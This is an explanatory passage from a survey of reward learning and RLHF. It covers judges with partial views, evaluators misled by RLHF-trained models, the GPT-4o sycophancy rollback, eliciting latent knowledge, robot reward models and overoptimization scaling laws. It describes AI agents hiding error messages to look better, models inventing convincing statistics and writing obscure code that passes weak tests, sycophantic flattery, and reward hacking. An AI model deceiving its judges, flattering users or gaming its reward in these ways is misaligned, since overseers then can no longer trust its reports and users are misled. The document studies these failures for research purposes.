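where the sum runs over all sequences s. The judge prefers o to o′ with probability σ(β(Ĝ(o) − Ĝ(o′))). The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how reliably the judge picks the attempt they rate higher. Real people are less consistent than this, so Lang and colleagues regard the model as optimistic.

Standard RLHF treats the judge as having seen everything. If each state always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons it learns the return G_obs(s) = Ĝ(O(s)), up to a constant, where O(s) is what the judge sees when s happens. The agent therefore maximises

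J_obs(π) = E[G_obs(s)]

instead of the true expected return J(π) = E[G(s)]. The two are equal for a judge who knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly, because such a judge's overestimates and underestimates cancel out. No real judge knows that much.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The *overestimation error* of an attempt is how far G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is how far G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, both relative to the truly best policy.

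A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy and also looks better to the judge. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy but also a lower true return. In overjustification, the policy gives up too much return to keep the judge better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, when fifteen minutes would do, and leaves no time to discuss what comes next.

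"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if RLHF picks a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to the judge, then the chosen policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Let J be a policy's true expected return and J_obs its expected return as estimated by the judge. For any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The chosen policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so this difference is larger for the chosen policy. It must therefore have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

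One of their examples shows both. An agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Installing the driver adds 1 to the reward and installing CUDA adds another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The agent can also run the CUDA installer with a setting that discards error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 6. The judge reads only the log. If the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, the judge can't tell whether the agent stopped after the driver or tried CUDA, failed and hid the error.

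Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the judge thinks a silent log hides a failure half the time. An open failure returns 1 − 5 = −4, and the judge sees it. A hidden failure returns −5, but the judge values the silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A successful install returns 11, so the judge values hiding errors at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. The first two columns of numbers in the table cover this case. The last two cover a case where CUDA installs only one time in ten and the judge thinks a silent log hides a failure nine times in ten.

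| Policy | True return, trusting judge | Apparent return, trusting judge | True return, suspicious judge | Apparent return, suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting judge, RLHF picks the policy that hides errors, which is called deceptive inflation. With the suspicious judge, the best policy is to stop after installing the driver, but stopping looks like a cover-up to the judge. RLHF instead picks a policy that attempts an installation that will probably fail, which is called overjustification, because the logged failure at least proves that nothing is hidden.

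In the first case, RLHF would have selected the best policy, open logging, if the judge had believed that more than five in six silent logs hid a failure. But when CUDA succeeds less than a third of the time, RLHF won't select stopping, however suspicious the judge is. Stopping always produces a silent log, while trying CUDA with errors hidden produces the same log at worst and a visible success at best.

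### What comparisons can reveal about the true reward

Designers might try to correct for the judge's limited view. Suppose they know the judge's beliefs exactly and have unlimited comparisons. If the judge saw everything, the comparisons would fix the true return of every attempt up to an added constant, which has no effect on the best policy. With a partial view, they fix only the judge's estimates. Lang and colleagues prove that another return function G̃ fits the same comparisons exactly when

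G̃ = G + G′ + c

Here c is a constant, and G′ is any return function that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under the judge's beliefs for every possible observation. The set of all such G′ is called the *ambiguity*.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors. Suppose the judge considers the two cases equally likely. The true reward for success is 10 in either case, but the judge would make the same choices if success were worth −90 with errors logged and 110 with errors discarded. Even with a perfect model of the judge, a learner could infer the second set of rewards and train an agent to hide its errors.

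The ambiguity sometimes disappears. In a similar example, a silent log means that the agent either installed NumPy quietly or stopped early. Other logs determine the value of stopping early, so the value of the quiet installation can be calculated from the judge's average.

Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which standard RLHF chose a wrong policy. Correcting for the judge's beliefs produced the best policy in three of them, but in one of those three the theory did not determine the answer, and they attributed the success to luck. They also proved that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

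Finding out what a judge believes is harder, because nobody assigns a probability to every possible history of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to the reward. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a theory of these beliefs.

### Evaluators with three minutes

A judge who is short of time can also miss part of an answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people in a hurry. One small model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote Python programs for algorithm problems.

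For the questions, the reward came from one of two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest unit tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators, who had mostly written two or three simple tests in a pilot.

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more money for correct verdicts. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), too long for most people to read in three minutes.

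| Task and training reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it got wrong can't explain the rise. Evaluator laziness can't explain it either, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

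The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the code often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its clear structure made its mistake easy to find.

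When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behavior, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The study doesn't measure how large the effect is in current systems. Its models had about seven billion parameters each, and it didn't vary the evaluators' skill or the time they had.

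*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a simulated marketplace. After RLHF, the evaluator gave more than 80 percent of responses the top rating. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements) all became more common.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

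The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's tests before release had looked good. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but a test of user approval was unlikely to expose a model that had learned to seek approval at the user's expense. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' concerns. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user tests look good.

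In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who clicks thumbs-up has read the reply but hasn't yet experienced its consequences. However, OpenAI made several changes at once and presented its diagnosis as an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

### Giving the judge more to go on

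When ratings fail because they come too early, one remedy is to ask for them later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see a table of product features, such as a television's resolution, but the shopper had to ask about them. During training, a language model played the shopper. In the standard version, the shopper rated the chatbot straight after deciding what to buy. In the hindsight version, the shopper first learned from a simulation whether the product met their needs. A false claim about a television's resolution could raise the immediate rating, but it couldn't change whether that television met the shopper's needs in the simulation.

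When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, the shopper's satisfaction rose while the true value of its purchases fell below zero. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people try the two chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. At first, people rated them almost equally, giving the standard chatbot 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. After learning whether the product met their needs, they rated the standard chatbot 2.65 and the hindsight-trained one 3.71. With the standard chatbot, 64 percent regretted their decision, compared with 23 percent with the other.

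This is a large gain, but whether a television has 8K resolution is a fact that a simulator can look up. It would be much harder to simulate the result of advice about a career or a marriage. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture processes with many stages.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) describe the judge to the model rather than changing the judge. Each training prompt includes a label describing how easily the judge is swayed. When the model is used after training, the label describes a judge who can't be swayed at all.

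They tested this on a small Qwen model that had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and endorsing it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the evaluator. Without labels, the model endorsed 47.9 percent of wrong answers. With labels, it endorsed 21.6 percent on average, but in three of the nine runs it never learned to use them. The test was also fairly easy, because honesty already earned more than agreement whenever endorsing a wrong answer earned less than 1 point. The model only had to extend that pattern to a stricter evaluator. To write the labels in practice, designers would also need to know how their judges go wrong.

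Other proposals use AI to show the judge more of the evidence. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers. A *critique* model points out flaws in an answer, and *decomposition* splits a task into parts small enough for a person to check. In the CUDA example, a critic with access to the agent's commands could point out the discarded error messages, so the judge would no longer have to guess.

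Wen and colleagues observe that most studies of such methods hadn't tested them on the kind of subtle, misleading errors that RLHF encouraged in their own experiment. A critic that catches ordinary bugs may miss these. In debate, there is also the risk that a debater trained to win learns whatever persuades the judge, who can still be persuaded of something false. Lang and colleagues mention a simpler option of combining many cheap ratings based on a partial view with a few expensive ones based on a full inspection.

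### Knowledge that no check reveals

Some facts would stay hidden even from a judge with plenty of help. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, calls information *accessible* if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on checkable facts also reports it correctly. All other information is *inaccessible*. For example, people can check a model's predictions of what Alice will say next. To predict well, the model may build a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check a report of her thoughts. Training the model to describe them would reward descriptions that sound plausible.

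Christiano worries that training can easily direct a model's full knowledge towards goals that can be measured, such as making money, but not towards leaving people better off, which can only partly be checked. He compares this to a company that bases every decision on easily measured results, and so lets its code, goodwill and everything else it doesn't measure deteriorate. He doubts that debate or decomposition would be enough on their own, because they would never reveal some of what a model knows.

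The problem of getting a model to report such knowledge is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set it out in a 2021 report of the same name for the Alignment Research Center. In the report's standard example, a model predicts what a set of cameras will record, and a planner looks for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering internally, but the predicted footage won't show it.

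Suppose designers train the model to answer questions about what really happened. It could learn to report what it represents internally, or to predict what a human judge would conclude from the footage. As long as the judge is right, both strategies give the same answers and earn the same reward.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove this formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. In one example, an agent learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, copying those mistakes earns more reward than honesty, so every agent that performs optimally is dishonest. If the labels are perfect in training but the engineer would misjudge harder code, honesty and imitation earn the same training reward. A training method that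 selects agents only by performance may then produce either an honest agent or one that imitates the engineer.

The theorem rules out certainty but doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. Real training favors some outcomes over others because neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and honesty may be simpler than imitating an engineer's blind spots. Harris and colleagues note that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels have corrected some but not all of its errors.

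The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine the inside of a model. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. It distinguished flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own RLHF-trained programming model. The probe may have missed information in that model, or the model may have been too small to represent that its programs were wrong.

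## Learning a reward model from other evidence

When no sensor or rule can supply the true reward, an owner can't score every step of a robot's thousands of hours of practice herself. Designers therefore gather a limited amount of evidence about what they want and train a reward model on it, and the reward model then scores the agent as often as training requires. The reward networks in the watering room learned from rewards the robot had sometimes seen. Other reward models learn from choices between two attempts, demonstrations, videos, or early signs of a late result. (Even a reward function the designers wrote themselves can serve as evidence of what they meant.)

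### From comparisons to a policy

The most widely used method asks people to compare two attempts. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, preferred comparisons to scores because people gave them more consistently. Their method runs three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy using the rewards that the reward model predicts.
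2. A program picks pairs of short clips from the agent's behaviour, and a person says which clip is better or that they are equally good.
3. The training program fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

The third process needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the predicted rewards in clip A add up to r_A and those in clip B to r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

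P(A preferred) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose clip A shows the robot watering a dry fern and scores 1.5, while clip B shows it missing the pot and scores 0.5. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A is exp(1.5)/(exp(1.5) + exp(0.5)), or about 0.73. If the two scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5, and if A's score were 3 points higher than B's, it would be about 0.95. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every clip's score would not change these probabilities. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings is used to predict who will win.

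The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and if they pick B, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss. If people pick A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, so how often people choose A determines how much higher the model scores it. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, because people make mistakes however large the gap is.

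### The reference-policy penalty

For language models, the two clips become two answers to the same prompt. Developers usually train the reward model first, then train the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × D(π‖π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

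D(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The sum runs over all answers y. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. If the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time and the trained policy gives the first 90 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. A policy that always gives one answer has a divergence of ln(1/p), where p is that answer's probability under the reference policy. This is about 6.9 if p is one in a thousand, and only twice that if p is one in a million.

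The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers that people compared to train the reward model, and the constant β sets its strength. The policy that maximises the expression gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). If two answers are equally likely under π_ref and their scores differ by 1, the policy chooses the higher-scoring one over the other with probability 0.73 when β = 1, and almost every time when β = 0.1.

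### The backflip

The 2017 work had no reference-policy penalty. It trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Christiano and colleagues first tested their method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent. With about 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than the same algorithm trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

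They then taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, for which no reward function existed. This took 900 comparisons of one- to two-second clips and less than an hour of a person's time. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the result by watching it, so the experiment is more a demonstration than a measurement. It still showed that people can teach a behaviour they can recognise but could not write as a formula or perform with the robot's body.

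### Demonstrations and the rewards that explain them

When people can perform a task, designers can record them doing it and infer a reward that would explain their behaviour. This method, called *inverse reinforcement learning*, requires a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. Some methods assume that every action is optimal, while others assume that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value, so that a demonstrator makes small mistakes more often than large ones.

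Several reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which ones remain possible even with unlimited data. Suppose the owner always waters dry ferns and never wet ones. A reward of +1 for watering a dry fern and −1 for watering a wet one would explain this, but so would +1 and −1,000. Adding a potential-based bonus, like one based on a boat's distance to the finish, also wouldn't change the best behaviour. The demonstrations barely constrain the reward in places the owner never goes.

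This ambiguity is often harmless. If the robot will work in the same house and only needs an optimal policy, any reward with the same optimal policies will do. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the house changes. Suppose the robot's spout hits the pot nine times in ten. The true reward is +1 for a hit and −0.2 for a spill, which averages 0.88. A reward of 0.8 for a hit and 1.6 for a spill also averages 0.88, so it explains the demonstrations equally well. In a new house where the spout hits only one time in ten, the true average is −0.08, but the second reward averages 1.52, so a robot trained on it would pour even though it usually spills. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics differ, a reward learned this way can have any average. Their proof requires a reward that depends on what happens after the action, as this one does.

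A person could settle the question by comparing a clip of a hit with a clip of a spill. Under the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited comparisons of clips of every length determine the reward of every possible step. A person who never makes mistakes provides less information than one who sometimes does. Their choices show only that a healthy fern is better than a sickly one and a sickly one better than a dead one, so the robot can't tell whether to risk a treatment that cures half the ferns and kills the rest. If a person errs more often when two outcomes are close in value, the robot can also infer how much better one outcome is than the other, provided the errors follow the assumed formula. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people rarely fit such formulas perfectly.

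### Early outcomes in place of late ones

Sometimes the true reward arrives years too late to train on. Economists face this problem when they evaluate a job-training programme by its effect on lifetime earnings. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) combine several early outcomes into a prediction of the late one. They fit the prediction to older data that include both, then apply it to a new programme whose late outcomes are still unknown. In a California job-training experiment, researchers could have used employment in the first six quarters instead of waiting nine years, and their standard errors would have been 35 percent smaller.

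The method depends on two assumptions, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) restates. *Surrogacy* means that, given the early outcomes, knowing who received the programme does not help predict the late outcome. *Comparability* means that early and late outcomes have the same relationship in the old data as in the new experiment.

Surrogacy fails if the programme also affects the late outcome in a way that the early measurements miss. It can also fail when a hidden factor influences both the early and late outcomes, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. For instance, keen users of an app may both use it more and stay longer, so pushing everyone to use it more will raise retention less than the old data suggest. In the worst case, short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls, which statisticians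 call the surrogate paradox.

Suppose in the past, 80 percent of an app's heavy users and 40 percent of its light users stayed for a year, and half of all users were heavy, so retention was 60 percent. A new feed raises the share of heavy users to 70 percent, so the index predicts 68 percent retention. But if the feed also tires people, so that only 60 percent of heavy users and 30 percent of light users stay, retention falls to 51 percent.

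An economist usually applies the index to a programme designed for other reasons. An agent that uses the index as its reward tries many actions and keeps those with the highest predictions, so it is more likely to settle on one that breaks the assumption.

### Robots that learn from video

Most robot tasks outside a factory or simulator have no ready-made reward. A kitchen, for example, has no sensor that registers when a mug is in the sink. Researchers now train vision-language models, which take in images and text, to score how well a robot in a video followed an instruction.

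One obstacle is that most robot videos show successes. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, therefore turned successes into failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a failure if the instruction was to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Their model scores each video against a *rubric*, a written description of what earns each mark:

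| Mark | Final state of the task |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | All requirements met |

In simulation, robots learned nearly as well from a model's ratings on a five-level scale as from the true reward, but considerably worse from a model that predicted only success or failure. Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks and tested each policy 20 times.

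| Source of reward | Toy monkey moved onto towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Those robots started with a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave robots a harder test, starting them with random actions and training them only on a model's scores. Their model writes out what has changed in the video before it gives a progress score. Robots trained with it reached at least 50 percent success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with 7 tasks with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini. With RoboReward, robots almost never succeeded outside one set of simulated tasks.

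GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly through reward hacking, because they gave high scores to robots that hadn't done the task. SOLE-R1 more often failed because its scores were too flat or noisy to learn from. When Schroeder and colleagues trained a version of SOLE-R1 on expert behaviour only, reward hacking rose substantially. Lee and colleagues found something similar on their benchmark, where the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 marks when it was trained without the artificial failures. A reward model apparently needs to be trained on many kinds of failure to recognise failure.

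Reward models still have trouble detecting when a robot handles the wrong object. *Robometer* (2026) reports that in cluttered scenes, RoboReward often gave the top score to a robot that was handling something other than the target bowl. *CriticHack* (2026) tests what happens when robots are trained with reward models that make such errors. In one of its tasks, a robot must stack a bright red cube on a block while a similar cube lies nearby. A simulator records which cube the robot stacked, but the reward model never sees that record. According to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), training against a fixed reward model could increase both successes and wrong-object failures. Both can rise because some robots had previously stacked nothing. A designer who looked only at the success rate would miss the increase in wrong-object failures.

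### Low error, high regret

A reward model can be accurate on its training data and still produce a bad policy. Suppose the training data comes from the watering robot's old policy. On 999 steps in 1,000, the robot does something ordinary worth +1, which the reward model predicts exactly. On the remaining step it pours water on the television, which is worth −10, but the model predicts +2. The model's average error is 12/1,000, or 0.012. An agent that maximises the predicted reward pours water on the television at every step, for a regret of 11 per step.

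The average error weights each mistake by its frequency in the data, and training the policy changes those frequencies. The television looks better than the ordinary actions only if the model overrates it by more than 11. If the old policy hits the television once in a thousand steps, this mistake adds at least 0.011 to the average error, so an average error below 0.011 would rule it out. If the old policy hits the television only once in a million steps, the average error must be below 0.000011 to rule it out.

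Fluri and colleagues prove a general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). For a given data distribution that covers every possibility, a small enough error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But for any error threshold, there are realistic distributions on which a reward model can meet the threshold and still lead to high regret.

They show that a penalty for leaving the reference policy doesn't remove the problem. In the television example, with the old policy as the reference and β = 0.1, the best policy under the penalised objective still soaks the television on about 96 percent of steps. At β = 1 it does so on fewer than 0.3 percent of steps, but a penalty that strong would also keep the robot from learning many useful but rare behaviours.

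Christiano and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Collecting comparisons throughout training helps because people then see what the current policy does. In the television example, they would see the water on the screen and correct the reward model.

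### How well tests predict results

Developers want to know whether a reward model is good before they spend money training with it. For language models, the standard test is ranking accuracy, which is popular because it requires only people's preferences, not the true reward.

It predicts results poorly. Shang and colleagues, whose harm-aware version does somewhat better, found similar patterns when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, and when a GPT model judged the trained models' answers. One reason is that ranking accuracy ignores the size of the gaps. A reward model that scores every good answer 0.51 and every bad one 0.50 ranks them perfectly, but basic policy gradient would learn from it very slowly. (GRPO would rescale the scores.)

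The robotics results look better. Across three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the robots trained with it. However, they mostly compared one reward model at different stages of its training, on the same tasks the robots then learned. Shang and colleagues compared 13 separate reward models, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. On the real robot arm, the more accurate reward model also gave better results, but the comparison included only two models.

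A test can also measure the wrong thing. A common test of graders for robot tasks checks whether the progress they predict rises over time in videos of successful attempts. Liang and colleagues ran this and other tests on 27 graders, using 1,117 videos of real robots labeled to show both progress and setbacks. A baseline that tracked only elapsed time and ignored the video got a perfect score on the common test, higher than any of the graders. The smaller RoboReward model scored 0.81 out of 1 on that test but detected only 4 percent of the setbacks. GPT-6.1 Sol, when it saw the whole video, scored 0.90 and detected 24 percent. None of the graders could report that the camera had missed the decisive part of the scene, and many still reported progress when none of the task was visible.

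The same graders can help choose among finished attempts. The top tenth of attempts by RoboReward score contained about twice as many complete successes as a random tenth. Liang and colleagues conclude that the harder a designer optimises against a reward model, the more accurate it must be. Choosing among finished attempts requires only a rough ranking, whereas training can push a policy towards whatever behaviour the reward model overrates.

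## What happens when an imperfect reward is optimised hard

Reward models always contain errors, yet training on them usually improves a language model, at least for a while. If training continues, the proxy reward can keep rising while the true reward falls. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law and usually quote it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The adage leaves open when the decline begins, how large it is and whether it happens with every proxy.

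### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a proxy can be safe to optimise no matter how training proceeds. They call two reward functions *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If J₁ is the proxy return, switching from π to π′ looks like progress and makes things worse. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true one.

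One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner, and the total is the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards are unhackable, because whenever one set of clean rooms has a higher proxy reward than another, its true reward is at least as high. If the proxy rewards only the attic, they are hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 rather than 0) but a lower true reward (1 rather than 2).

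The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 under both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy now ranks a worse policy above a better one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. Their theorem covers any decision process with finitely many states and actions in which the agent can reach every state. It applies to any set of policies that depend only on the current state, provided the set contains an *open set*, meaning some policy together with all policies whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them is *trivial* and gives every policy the same return. The set of all policies meets this condition, and so does the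 set of policies whose return is within some fixed margin of the best, so a designer can't avoid the result by considering only well-trained agents.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. In the space of these visit counts, the return under each reward function increases fastest in one direction. Unless two reward functions share that direction, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. An open set contains all sufficiently small steps from any of its points, so it contains such a step.

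For a finite set of policies, by contrast, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two policies in the set have different visit counts. The cleaning robot had a finite set of eight policies until it could randomise.

Hackability does not measure harm. A proxy that misranks two policies with true returns of 99.9 and 100 is as hackable as one that ranks a disastrous policy above a good one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a hackable pair of proxy and true rewards may still produce a policy that does more good than harm. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward even if training would never find them. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very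 unlikely to solve climate change. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

Later definitions compare fewer policies. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the older definition to two policies, the reference policy and the best policy under the current proxy. A proxy can be unhackable on these two policies and still misrank many others.

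### The gold reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the classic experiment on how far the true reward rises before it falls. Tracking the true reward with human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used up to 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

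They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning, mostly without a penalty for leaving the reference policy. In both cases they measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

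Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constant α determines how strongly the true reward rises, and β determines how strongly the errors lower it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

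To see what such a curve implies, take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25. These are round numbers for illustration.

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Sampling 16 answers yields 90 percent of the possible gain. The gain peaks at a divergence of 4, which takes about 148 answers, and disappears at a divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million. Nobody would sample that many answers to a prompt, so best-of-n is a fairly forgiving way to use a flawed reward model.

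Nothing similar limits reinforcement learning, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. In its formula, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Reinforcement learning also moves much further from the starting model than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. They look more alike at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score at its peak.

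Larger reward models delayed the fall. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every reward model size, while β shrank as the reward model grew. With α = 1, lowering β only from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a divergence of 7.4 to about 20 and raises the best gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, but training on four times as many improved it substantially.

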